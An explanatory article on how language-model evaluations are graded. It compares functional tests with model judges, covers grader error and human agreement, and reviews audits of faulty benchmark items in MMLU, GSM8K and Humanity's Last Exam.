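# Functional tests and model judges: grading language models so that the results can be understood and repeated

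## How a model's answer becomes a score

An evaluation of a language model is a set of questions or assignments and a method for scoring the model's answers. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a new version is better than the last one. Companies use them to pick a model for a help desk, and government institutes use them to find out what a model could help a criminal do. A person can grade a few hundred answers by reading them, but comparing many models produces far more text than anyone wants to read, so a program or a second language model usually does the grading. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores individual items without direct human judgement of correctness.

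### From item to average

An evaluation is made up of items, each of which is one question or assignment together with whatever is needed to grade it. Other writers call an item a task, a sample or a test case.

Here is an item for a shop's help desk. The prompt contains the shop's policy, which allows returns for 30 days after purchase, and a message from a customer who bought a kettle 25 days ago and wants the money back. The model must reply in at most 50 words, and it must write its answer as JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. There are two fields (or keys): "reply" holds the text for the customer, and "refund_due" holds true or false. The item also contains a reference answer, which is the answer stored with an item as correct:

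```
{"reply": "Your purchase is within the 30-day return window, so we will refund it.",
 "refund_due": true}
```

A test setup, or harness, consists of the code, prompts, tools and limits within which the model runs. It gives the model the item and saves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. The transcript is a few lines long for the kettle item, but it can be very long for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a database.

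A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then turns the answer into a score. The simplest score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The overall score is the average, so a model that passes 150 of 200 items scores 75%. Models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so evaluators may run each item several times. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by the AI developer Anthropic, calls each attempt a "trial".

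The average score can mislead even when every grade is right, if the model's training data included the evaluation's items or solutions, a problem called contamination. A model trained on the kettle question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to apply a returns policy. The evaluation guidebook from Hugging Face's Open Evals team compares this to examining a student on questions the student already knows.

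### Two answers, four graders

Suppose one model gives answer A and another gives answer B.

```
A: {"reply": "You are still in time. Send the kettle back and you will get your money.",
    "refund_due": true}

B: {"reply": "Your purchase is not within the 30-day return window, so we will not refund it.",
    "refund_due": true}
```

A is correct. B is contradictory because the field that the shop's software reads triggers a refund, while the text that the customer reads is a refusal.

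Exact match, the oldest and simplest grader, compares the answer with the reference answer character by character. It fails both A and B, which is wrong for A and right for B only by luck. Evaluators often normalize the texts first by removing differences in spacing, capitals or punctuation, but A's wording would still differ from the reference. Exact match suits answers that have only one written form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

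A functional test is a program that checks whether an answer, or the state it leaves behind, meets a stated condition, and returns pass or fail. For the kettle there are three conditions:

- the answer parses as JSON and has the two required keys;
- the text under "reply" has at most 50 words;
- "refund_due" is true.

Both answers pass (each reply has 15 words). The test never compares wording, so it accepts A's phrasing but does not detect the contradiction in B. The third condition is an exact match on a single field, which works because the field has only two possible values. When an answer fails, the evaluator can find out which condition it broke.

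The "state it leaves behind" matters once models act as well as write. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database, which a program can check. If the kettle item let the model issue the refund itself, a functional test could check the shop's payment records in the same way.

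A person who knows the policy would pass A and fail B within seconds. People also notice faults that nobody thought to list, such as a rude tone or a promise the shop cannot keep. But they disagree with each other. A strict reader might mark A down for not mentioning the 30 days, and another might not care. A hand label is a qualified person's verdict used to check a grader.

The last of the four graders is a model judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare a language model's answers. The literature mostly calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", and sometimes an "autograder". The evaluator gives the judge the policy, the customer's message, the answer and some instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Because the judge processes the meaning of the reply, it can accept A's wording and catch the contradiction in B, though it may fail to do either. For counting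 words, a one-line program is the better tool. Anthropic lists three weaknesses of model graders: they are non-deterministic, so a second run may return a different verdict; they cost more than code; and they need calibration against human graders.

One item can have several graders. In Anthropic's example, also about a refund, a program checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund has gone through and the agent verified the customer's identity. A model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, or weight the scores and set a threshold. For the kettle, the three conditions plus one question to a judge ("does the reply agree with refund_due?") would probably distinguish A from B.

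### When the grader is wrong

Exact match rejected A, which is correct. That is a false fail. The functional test accepted B, which is wrong, and that is a false pass. Every grader that returns pass or fail can make both errors, and hand labels are how evaluators count them. Suppose qualified people label 100 answers to refund items and find 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a grader then grades the same 100:

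| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct (80) | 72 true passes | 8 false fails |
| Answer is wrong (20) | 5 false passes | 15 true fails |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a grader accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 15 of 20, or 75%.

A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones would report a score of 77% for a model whose true score is 80%. The two scores are close only because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel. For a weaker model with 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, the same grader would pass 18 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and report 38% instead of 20%. The reported gap between the two models would be 39 points, when the real gap is 60. A single "accuracy" figure for a grader is therefore not enough to show how far it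 will distort scores, because the distortion depends on which error it makes and how many wrong answers it has to grade.

### The forms of model judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge, which evaluators can combine.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. This takes only one call to the judge per answer. But the scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

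In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 15 for six models and 190 for twenty. The verdict is only relative, so the winning answer can still be bad.

In reference-guided grading, the prompt includes a reference answer for the judge to compare against. This helps most on questions the judge might get wrong. Zheng and colleagues tried it on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders to GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and used its solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the incorrect answers it was judging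 had misled it.

Evaluators later added the rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. A rubric for the kettle example might give two points if the reply agrees with "refund_due", one if it tells the customer what to do next, and one for courtesy. Reply A would get all four points and reply B at most one. Both people and models can grade from a rubric. Because the criteria are written down, others can see and dispute them.

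### Why model judges spread

For most of the field's history, evaluators graded free text automatically by counting the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, measure how many words or short runs of words the two have in common. In the kettle example, this kind of scoring favors the wrong answer, B. The reference reply has 13 words. B contains all 13 and adds "not" twice, so a simple word-recall score gives it 100%. A, the correct answer, shares three words with the reference ("the", "will" and "your") and gets 23%.

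The same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best available tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being evaluated. The alternative was to pay people to grade the answers. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard, but expensive and slow. Each new model also needs a new round of grading.

Zheng and colleagues offered evidence that a model could replace human judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Excluding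 ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time on the initial questions, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. When the researchers showed people a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, they considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

The 85% became the standard argument for model judges, but it excludes ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. These included every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, because the researchers asked for each verdict twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the two conflicted. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models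 of similar quality to nearly 100% where one model was far better, and most people who run an evaluation today are comparing models that are close. The votes also measured which answer people preferred rather than which was correct.

Later work has been less favorable to model judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-examined MT-Bench and found that human voters agreed with each other 83% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with them 67% of the time. It also computed Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and 0.8 is a common threshold for reliable labels. Alpha was only 0.48 among humans and 0.40 between GPT-4 and humans. The 67% is close to the 2023 figure with ties and the 83% is close to the figure without them, so different handling of ties may explain part of the gap. The low alpha among humans matters more, because if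 people barely agree on which answer is better, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it judges well.

Agreement figures can also mislead when a study pools several people's votes into one label. Pooling cancels out individual quirks, so a judge can match the pooled label more often than any two people match each other and still be no better than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this in software-engineering tasks. In one comparison, GPT-4 reached an agreement of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the human raters reached 0.40 with one another. When GPT-4 was compared with individual raters instead, its lead shrank to 0.07, and in some other tasks the same kind of comparison put the judge behind the humans. This problem does not affect the MT-Bench figures, because Zheng and colleagues compared individuals with individuals.

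### The case for doing without them

Clémentine Fourrier, a researcher at Hugging Face, opposed using language models as judges at all. She ran the company's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that had evaluated about 7,400 models by July 2024. That month she said on *Benchmarks 201*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, "I think people should stop using LLMS judges". She argued that judges introduce subtle biases, such as biases toward long answers or the output of their own model family. For people who insisted on using a judge, she recommended a small open model such as Prometheus or JudgeLM, so that others could repeat the result. She advised using it only to choose the better of two answers, never to give a score.

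In the same interview she praised IFEval, which her team had just added to the leaderboard. IFEval is a 2023 set of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required file format. She described it as "like unit tests, but for language". Unit tests are small programs that software engineers use to check their code. The first two conditions of the kettle item can also be verified by a program.

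The guidebook from Open Evals, whose benchmark recommendations date from November 2025, states her rule as a preference. It says that, when possible, "functional testing and rule-based verifiers should be chosen over model judges", because people can understand and debug them. It also has a long chapter on using judges well, and it acknowledges that extending functional tests beyond instruction-following "requires creativity". NAAIMES takes a similar position. Its guidance reserves model judges for items without answers that a program can verify, and asks evaluators to validate the judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Few people now defend using a judge to check whether JSON parses. They still disagree about answers like B, where the fault lies in what the text means, and about how far better-designed items could let a program detect such faults.

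## Choosing tasks and data that people can understand

Every grader compares an answer with something a person put into the item, such as a reference answer, a condition or a rubric. If that material is wrong, even a perfect grader returns the wrong score. Evaluators therefore have to check the items before the grader, and they can only check items they understand.

An item is understandable if a competent reader can do four things:

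- state what the item asks;
- say why the reference answer is right;
- see why a given answer passed or failed;
- say what ability a pass shows.

A competent reader is someone with a working knowledge of the subject, which may exclude most of the public. Open Evals describes GPQA, a 2023 set of biology, chemistry and physics questions, as answerable only by PhD students in the right field. A chemistry question from GPQA can meet all four conditions, but a chemist has to check it.

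### A question that works and one that does not

Clémentine Fourrier, who argued against model judges, also helped to build GAIA, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants that can browse the web and read files. One example from the easiest level in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that ran from January to May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The reference answer is 90, which the question's writer found in eight steps and eight minutes, mostly by searching and clicking.

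MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for years developers routinely reported their models' scores on it. Its makers collected the questions from exams, textbooks and websites, and copied some of them incompletely. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a medical question without its photograph and a biology question that begins "Refer to question 15". *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reprints a mathematics question that consists only of the words "A curve is given parametrically by the equations" and the answer options π/2, π, 2 + π and 2π.

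| | GAIA's trial question | MMLU's curve question |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | The enrollment of one identifiable trial | Unknown |
| Why the reference answer is right | The trial's page lists 90 | Nobody can say without the equations |
| Why an answer passes or fails | It is 90, or it is not | It matches a stored letter, or it does not |
| What a pass shows | The model can find a stated fact on a public website | A lucky guess or a memorized letter |

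The curve question still produces a score. A model that picks at random passes it a quarter of the time, and a model trained on the question and its reference answer may pass it every time.

Even a pass on the trial question shows less than the table suggests, because GAIA scores only the final answer. GPT-4 without a browser got some web questions right, mostly because it had memorized the facts it needed to combine. Someone has to read the transcript to find out whether a pass came from searching or from memory.

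Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA around four principles. The questions should be simple in concept, even if tedious, and resemble things people really want from an assistant. They should be few and simple enough that a user can follow what a model did. Their answers should not be on the internet in plain text, so that a model has to work through the steps. Each answer should be a number, a few words or a short list, so that a program can compare it with the reference.

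Clear questions were hard to write. Two new people independently answered each of 623 drafts, and only 68% of the drafts were valid as written (47% at the hardest level). The team repaired or removed the rest. Often the writer had not noticed the ambiguity, such as a web page whose older and newer versions give different answers. Writing, checking and repairing took about two hours per question, or more than 900 hours for the set.

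People answered 92% of the valid questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. The human figure is slightly inflated because a question counted as valid only if at least one of the two checkers reached the intended answer, which excluded the questions both got wrong. The 92% is still good evidence that the remaining questions are clear.

### Checking a dataset before using it

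The first thing to find out is who wrote the items. Open Evals ranks experts first, then paid annotators, crowdsourced volunteers, language models, and finally Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Fourrier said on Latent Space that Mechanical Turk ranks low because many older datasets came from underpaid workers writing in a second language, and because 10,000 samples are hard to verify by hand. It also helps to know what instructions the writers had and whether someone other than its writer checked each item.

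Next, the evaluator should read 50 randomly chosen items. Open Evals requires evaluators to do this themselves instead of asking a language model to look for oddities. They should read the items as the test setup sends them to the model, because many faults arise in copying and don't appear in the original exams. Gema and colleagues found an MMLU astronomy question in which 10<sup>16</sup> had become 1016. Some chemistry questions originally had five options, and whoever cut them to four removed the correct one. One item on logical fallacies contains an argument but no question, because the instruction to name the fallacy was not copied from the source website.

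People who check items by reading them notice missing parts more reliably than wrong reference answers, because a plausible answer tends to look right beside the question. So two people should also solve the items without seeing the reference answers or each other's work. If they agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the reference answer is suspect. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or one of them may have made a mistake, and they need to discuss it.

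The last step is to record the error rate. Suppose 3 of the 50 items are faulty. That is 6%, but because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 17%. A benchmark of 1,000 items could therefore contain between about 10 and 170 faulty ones. Finding 12 faults in 200 items would give the same 6% with a narrower interval, about 3% to 10%. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a rate as high as 7%.

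How much a 6% error rate matters depends on how the faulty items affect each model's score. If every model fails them, a 10-point gap on the sound items shrinks to 9.4 points overall, which is tolerable. But if one model's training data contained the wrong reference answers, it can gain up to 6 points over a model that answers correctly. The problem is worst near the top of the scale. When 6% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 94%, so a model that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong answers.

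Fourrier said on Latent Space that people scored only 80-something percent on MMLU partly because some of their answers that were marked wrong were right. She said a model that scores well above people has "learned to predict very wrong stuff".

Evaluators should do this work before they see any model's scores. Someone who re-examines only the items that a favorite model failed will find only the faults that lowered that model's score.

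### What audits of reference answers have found

The best-documented audit is MMLU-Redux, from 2024. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find it. After weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty:

| Fault | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
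| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong reference answer | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Fewer than a quarter of the faults are wrong reference answers. More often, the question is too unclear for a competent reader to understand, or two of the options are defensible.

The faults also cluster by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, while nine subjects had no faults. An evaluator who plans to report a score for each subject needs to check a sample of questions from each one, because a subject can have many faults even when the overall error rate is low.

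The effect on virology scores was large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the questions and 93% on the sound ones, and it rose from 16th place to joint first. The change in score matters more than the change in rank, because only 43 virology questions passed the audit. Each is worth 2.3 points, and most of the ten models compared were within one or two questions of the top.

Audits contain mistakes too. In the same comparison, an older version of GPT-4 falls from 91% to 43% on the human sexuality subject once the faulty questions are removed. Their removal cannot explain the drop, because a model that scores 91% on the subject's 131 questions gets only about 12 wrong, and a score of 43% on the 83 sound questions in the sample would require about 47 wrong answers. The data must contain some other error.

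In the audit, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. Most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one correct option, so a model can pick the recorded answer simply because it is one of the correct ones. The suggestion by Gema and colleagues that the models may have memorized these questions is therefore doubtful.

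Vendrow and colleagues audited 15 older benchmarks that most people considered solved. They gave the questions to several leading models and then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses faulty questions where every model's answer matches the reference answer, so their counts of faults are minimums. They corrected wrong reference answers, removed badly written questions and called the revised sets "platinum benchmarks".

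The researchers removed 26 of 300 questions taken from GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school word problems, and corrected another. That makes 9% of the questions faulty, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5%. One of the removed questions has ten cow stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Models averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the cleaned set, so about half of their apparent mistakes came from faulty questions. For SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the share was 77%.

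The remaining mistakes were real, and the cleaning made them easier to see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. In one problem, 4,422 students travel in buses with six seats each. The model correctly divided and got 737, then wrote that a fraction of a bus is impossible and answered 738. On similar problems whose answer is a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time. People had been attributing the last few percent of errors on such benchmarks to bad questions, which would have hidden the pattern.

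The two audits overlapped on 100 high-school mathematics questions and disagreed on one. Vendrow and colleagues report that an MMLU-Redux expert had changed that question's correct reference answer to a wrong one. This is good agreement, though school mathematics is about the easiest subject to audit.

Harder benchmarks have had more errors in their reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other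 20% depended on interpretation.

The exam's organizers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18% for these kinds of subjects, or 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. The lower figure may be more accurate, because a paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong. But even with an 18% error rate, a model that always answered correctly would score only about 82%.

The errors were partly due to hasty review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify it fully. The selection rule also contributed, because the organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a correct answer is always marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

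This effect can be strong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the models failed. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, provided no model gives the wrong reference answer. The filter alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%, before any review.

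With errors on this scale, there is a serious chance that the reference answer is wrong when a strong model disagrees with it, so someone has to work through the problem again. A weak model's disagreements are nearly always the model's own mistakes. Rechecking only the failures can only raise a score, so an evaluator should also recheck a sample of the passes, because a model's answer and the reference answer can contain the same mistake.

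### Whether the items measure what the benchmark is named for

An item can have a clear question and a correct reference answer and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers also have to infer things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, from answers to questions.

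Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. They concluded that these weaknesses undermine claims based on the scores. A benchmark described as a test of "reasoning" or "safety" needs an argument that its items measure that quality.

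The fourth condition, saying what ability a pass shows, can help evaluators find this problem in a single item. It helps to list the ways a model could pass without that ability or fail despite having it. In the kettle question, the model must apply a returns policy and answer in JSON. A model that understands the policy but writes "refundDue" instead of "refund_due" fails. If the score is meant to measure how well models apply policies, that failure shouldn't count towards it, and the evaluator could report formatting separately. If the error really would break the shop's software, the failure should count, but the benchmark needs a different name.

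MMLU's professional law questions have the same problem. They are based on US law but don't specify this, so a model that answers correctly for another country is marked wrong. Access to tools can also change what a test measures. Open Evals points out that a knowledge test becomes a test of web search once the model can go online.

Transcripts sometimes show that a failure has little to do with the ability a benchmark is named after. Vendrow and colleagues found that three models, when asked which of two events happened second, nearly always named the one that happened first. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, worked out the order correctly and then gave the earlier event as its answer, an error that a reading test would count as poor comprehension. The researchers generated more questions with the same wording, and each of the three models failed over 85% of them. Other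 models had no difficulty with this wording, so a handful of such questions could change a ranking meant to reflect reading comprehension.

Making questions unambiguous also reduces a test's validity. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA's questions contain more detail than a real user would type. When users leave out details, a useful assistant chooses a trustworthy source and cites it. GAIA does not measure this ability, because vague questions rarely have only one right answer.

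### Items written by programs and models

Writing a question by hand takes hours, so many evaluators generate questions automatically. The safer way to do this is with an ordinary program that builds the question and the answer together. ZebraLogic, for example, starts from the solution to a logic puzzle and looks for a small set of clues that leads to it. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new numbers. New questions also help against contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training.

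Vendrow and colleagues found few or no faults in the three logic sets they audited, which they attribute to the sets having been generated by programs. But a mistake in a template repeats in every item generated from it. Evaluators should therefore read several items from each template, including ones with extreme values, to catch impossible quantities such as half a passenger or a negative number of apples.

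Language models can write a wider range of questions, but those questions need more checking. Open Evals recommends starting from trusted documents, cutting them into passages that make sense on their own, and asking a strong model to write questions and give the source of each. A model from a different family can then check each question and answer against the passage. People should still look at the data after every step.

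The source matters because it helps a reader explain why the reference answer is right. If the answer comes only from the model that wrote the question, the item can at best show whether another model agrees with the first, and a better model will be marked wrong wherever the first model was mistaken. Checking with a second model helps less than it seems to, since both models may misread an ambiguous question in the same way. The audit by Vendrow and colleagues missed faults for this reason too.

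Model-written questions may also be easier. FutureBench, a forecasting benchmark, takes some questions from betting markets and has a model write others from the news. According to Open Evals, models got about three quarters of the model-written questions right and did barely better than chance on the betting-market ones. This is a reason to report the two scores separately, though the comparison isn't controlled, because the two kinds of question cover different events.

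A question written backward from its answer may have other correct answers. In BrowseComp (2025), which tests whether a model can find obscure information online, the writer starts from a known answer, such as a particular paper, and writes clues that fit it. Another paper might also fit the clues, and a model that gave that paper as its answer would be marked wrong. Two people solving the question from scratch, as in GAIA's validation, might find the other paper.

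### When the tasks are harder than the readers

The main objection to using tasks people can easily understand is that they are too easy to show differences between strong models. Open Evals favors understandable tasks but acknowledges that the difficult knowledge benchmarks are becoming "indecipherable for humans". If a physicist needs a day for one calculation, nobody will quickly read through 50 of them, and most people who use the score could not follow even one.

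GAIA addressed this by making questions harder through additional steps while keeping each step simple. Mialon and colleagues compare this to puzzles that take a computer a long time to solve but very little time to check. The approach worked well in 2023, but by November 2025 Open Evals considered the easiest of GAIA's three levels saturated, meaning that it no longer separated good models from one another. Long chains of simple steps are still useful for testing assistants, but they cannot show whether a model can do advanced mathematics.

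A better reply comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) describes the proof, which was 17 million lines long. Nobody had to read it all, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

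People have to read the statement that the model proved. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader who knows Lean can compare that sentence with its Lean version. If the Lean version left out the requirement that a, b and c be positive, it would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and every model would fail the item. Someone also has to confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. They then have to trust the checker, a program that many people have examined and whose result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

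In terms of the four conditions, a competent reader can state what the task asks and why the proof passed, but can say why the result is right only in the limited sense that every step follows the rules. The pass shows that the model can produce a complete formal proof. Since Andrew Wiles published a proof of the theorem in 1995, the pass does not show that the model could have found the argument without his proof.

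So a task can be far too hard for its readers if the goal is short enough to read and a trustworthy program can check whether a model has reached it. This approach has limits even within mathematics. So many people know what Fermat's Last Theorem says that a mistake in the Lean version would soon be found, but 1,000 less famous theorems in a benchmark don't get that attention. If one of them is trivial because a condition is missing, the checker will accept a model's valid proof of it. The evaluator therefore again has to read 50 random items, though only the statements, not the proofs.

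Outside mathematics, the checker is usually weaker. Software tests run a program on only some inputs, so they can pass faulty code, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Many of the disputed questions in Humanity's Last Exam depend on what a chemical does in a test tube, which a proof checker cannot settle. Nobody has a complete formal statement of what makes a help-desk reply or a piece of legal advice good.

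Research calculations in physics fall in between. A program can compare a final formula with the reference answer, but a person has to derive the reference answer and can get it wrong. The most direct safeguard is to pay a second expert to derive it independently, but this roughly doubles the expert work on each problem. It takes less work to test the reference formula in special cases where physicists already know the result, for instance by setting a force to zero. A formula that fails such a test is certainly wrong, but it can also pass and still be wrong in every other case.

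## Choosing between a functional test and a model judge

Few tasks have anything as dependable as a proof checker, so evaluators usually have to choose between graders that all make mistakes. The standard advice is to use a program whenever one can do the job. Anthropic's developer documentation calls grading by code the fastest and most reliable method. The case for functional tests has five premises:

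- The verdict is unambiguous.
- Evaluators can trace a failure to a condition.
- The same output always gets the same verdict.
- Checking is cheap.
- The grader shares no taste or ancestry with the model it grades.

All five need some qualification.

### How far the five premises hold

The kettle test requires "refund_due" to be true, so any two people who read it will agree on which answers pass, though they may disagree about which answers deserve to. Anthropic describes an item from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in which an agent had to book a flight. The company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and it failed the item as written. A functional test therefore still depends on what the person who wrote the condition counts as success. It is still an improvement, because the writer decides once, in a form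 others can read, and before anyone knows which models the decision will favor. An airline that doesn't mind loopholes can change the condition. If a model judge's instructions ask only whether the agent "handled the booking well", nobody can look up the rule it applies, and the rule may change from one answer to the next.

A functional test's failures are easy to trace when the condition is small. If a reply to the kettle customer fails because it has 63 words, the evaluator can see why in the log. In a large software task, the log shows which test failed, but an engineer may need an hour to find the cause. Model judges also give reasons, and these are often easier to read than a log. But while the word count caused the failure, the judge's explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what determined the verdict. A rubric partly makes up for this, because when the judge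 returns a separate verdict on each criterion, the evaluator at least knows which one the answer missed.

A program that counts words will return the same count for the same text next year. Some functional tests are less stable because they call a live website, depend on today's date or run out of time on a slow machine. A stable test can also give the same wrong verdict every time, as exact match does when it rejects answer A. An evaluator can remove some of a judge's random errors by running it several times and taking the majority verdict, but rerunning a faulty test doesn't correct it. Stability makes scores easier to compare. If a model's score rises by three points under a stable test, its answers must have changed. If the score comes from a judge that runs on a company's servers, the rise may instead be due to an update to the judge.

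Functional tests are quick to run but often slow to write. Suppose a test takes three hours to write and debug, and a person needs ten minutes to grade an answer. Writing the test then takes as long as grading 18 answers by hand. A developer who runs the same items on every new version reaches that number in a day, while a company that compares two models once, on items that each need their own test, never does. A test saves less when the alternative is a model judge, since a call to a judge may cost a few cents and its instructions take less time to write than a test. The larger expense of using a judge is labeling answers by hand to find out how often it is wrong.

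Because automation costs little, Anthropic's documentation recommends many questions with slightly weaker automatic grading over a few that people grade well. This is sound advice if the grader's errors are random, because random errors average out as the number of questions grows. But adding questions does not reduce an error that always goes in the same direction.

Clémentine Fourrier has complained that model judges favor their own model family. She also warned on Latent Space that when developers train on the answers a judge prefers, they reinforce the judge's preferences and models become more alike. A functional test such as a word counter has no model family and no preferences to reinforce. But evaluators now often have a model write the tests, and if that model misreads an ambiguous task, its misreading can end up in the test conditions. A related model may then pass because it misread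 the task in the same way.

The other way is through training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to a pass. This could make models better at work that programs can grade than at other work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites two statements of this idea. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that agents perform best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, suggested it as one explanation for agents' strong results on MirrorCode, a benchmark whose tasks have precise, checkable specifications. Neither statement comes from a controlled experiment. If they are right, functional tests may compare models fairly but still make all of them look more useful than they are.

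### What the tests leave out

The main objection to functional tests is that a program can check only part of what people want. Fourrier accepts this. She told Latent Space that automated benchmarks are fair and reproducible but limited in scope, since a multiple-choice question can't measure how well a model writes poetry. The limit matters more when more of a task's value lies outside the test. It ought to matter least in software, because programmers already rely on tests in their own work. METR has twice compared tests with human review of the same code.

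METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports the smaller comparison. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. The agent could not see the tests that the projects' developers had written for these tasks, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

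Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong despite passing. METR estimated that repairing a submission that had passed would take a person about 26 minutes, a third of the time the original work took, so the agent's code was useful but unfinished. Faults such as missing documentation were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that test results are a poor predictor of such faults. This is weak evidence, though, because only four submissions passed. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software.

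For its larger study, from March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. The four reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project. A patch passes the benchmark if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

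The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, though the projects had accepted all of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or change their minds, about a third of the time. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

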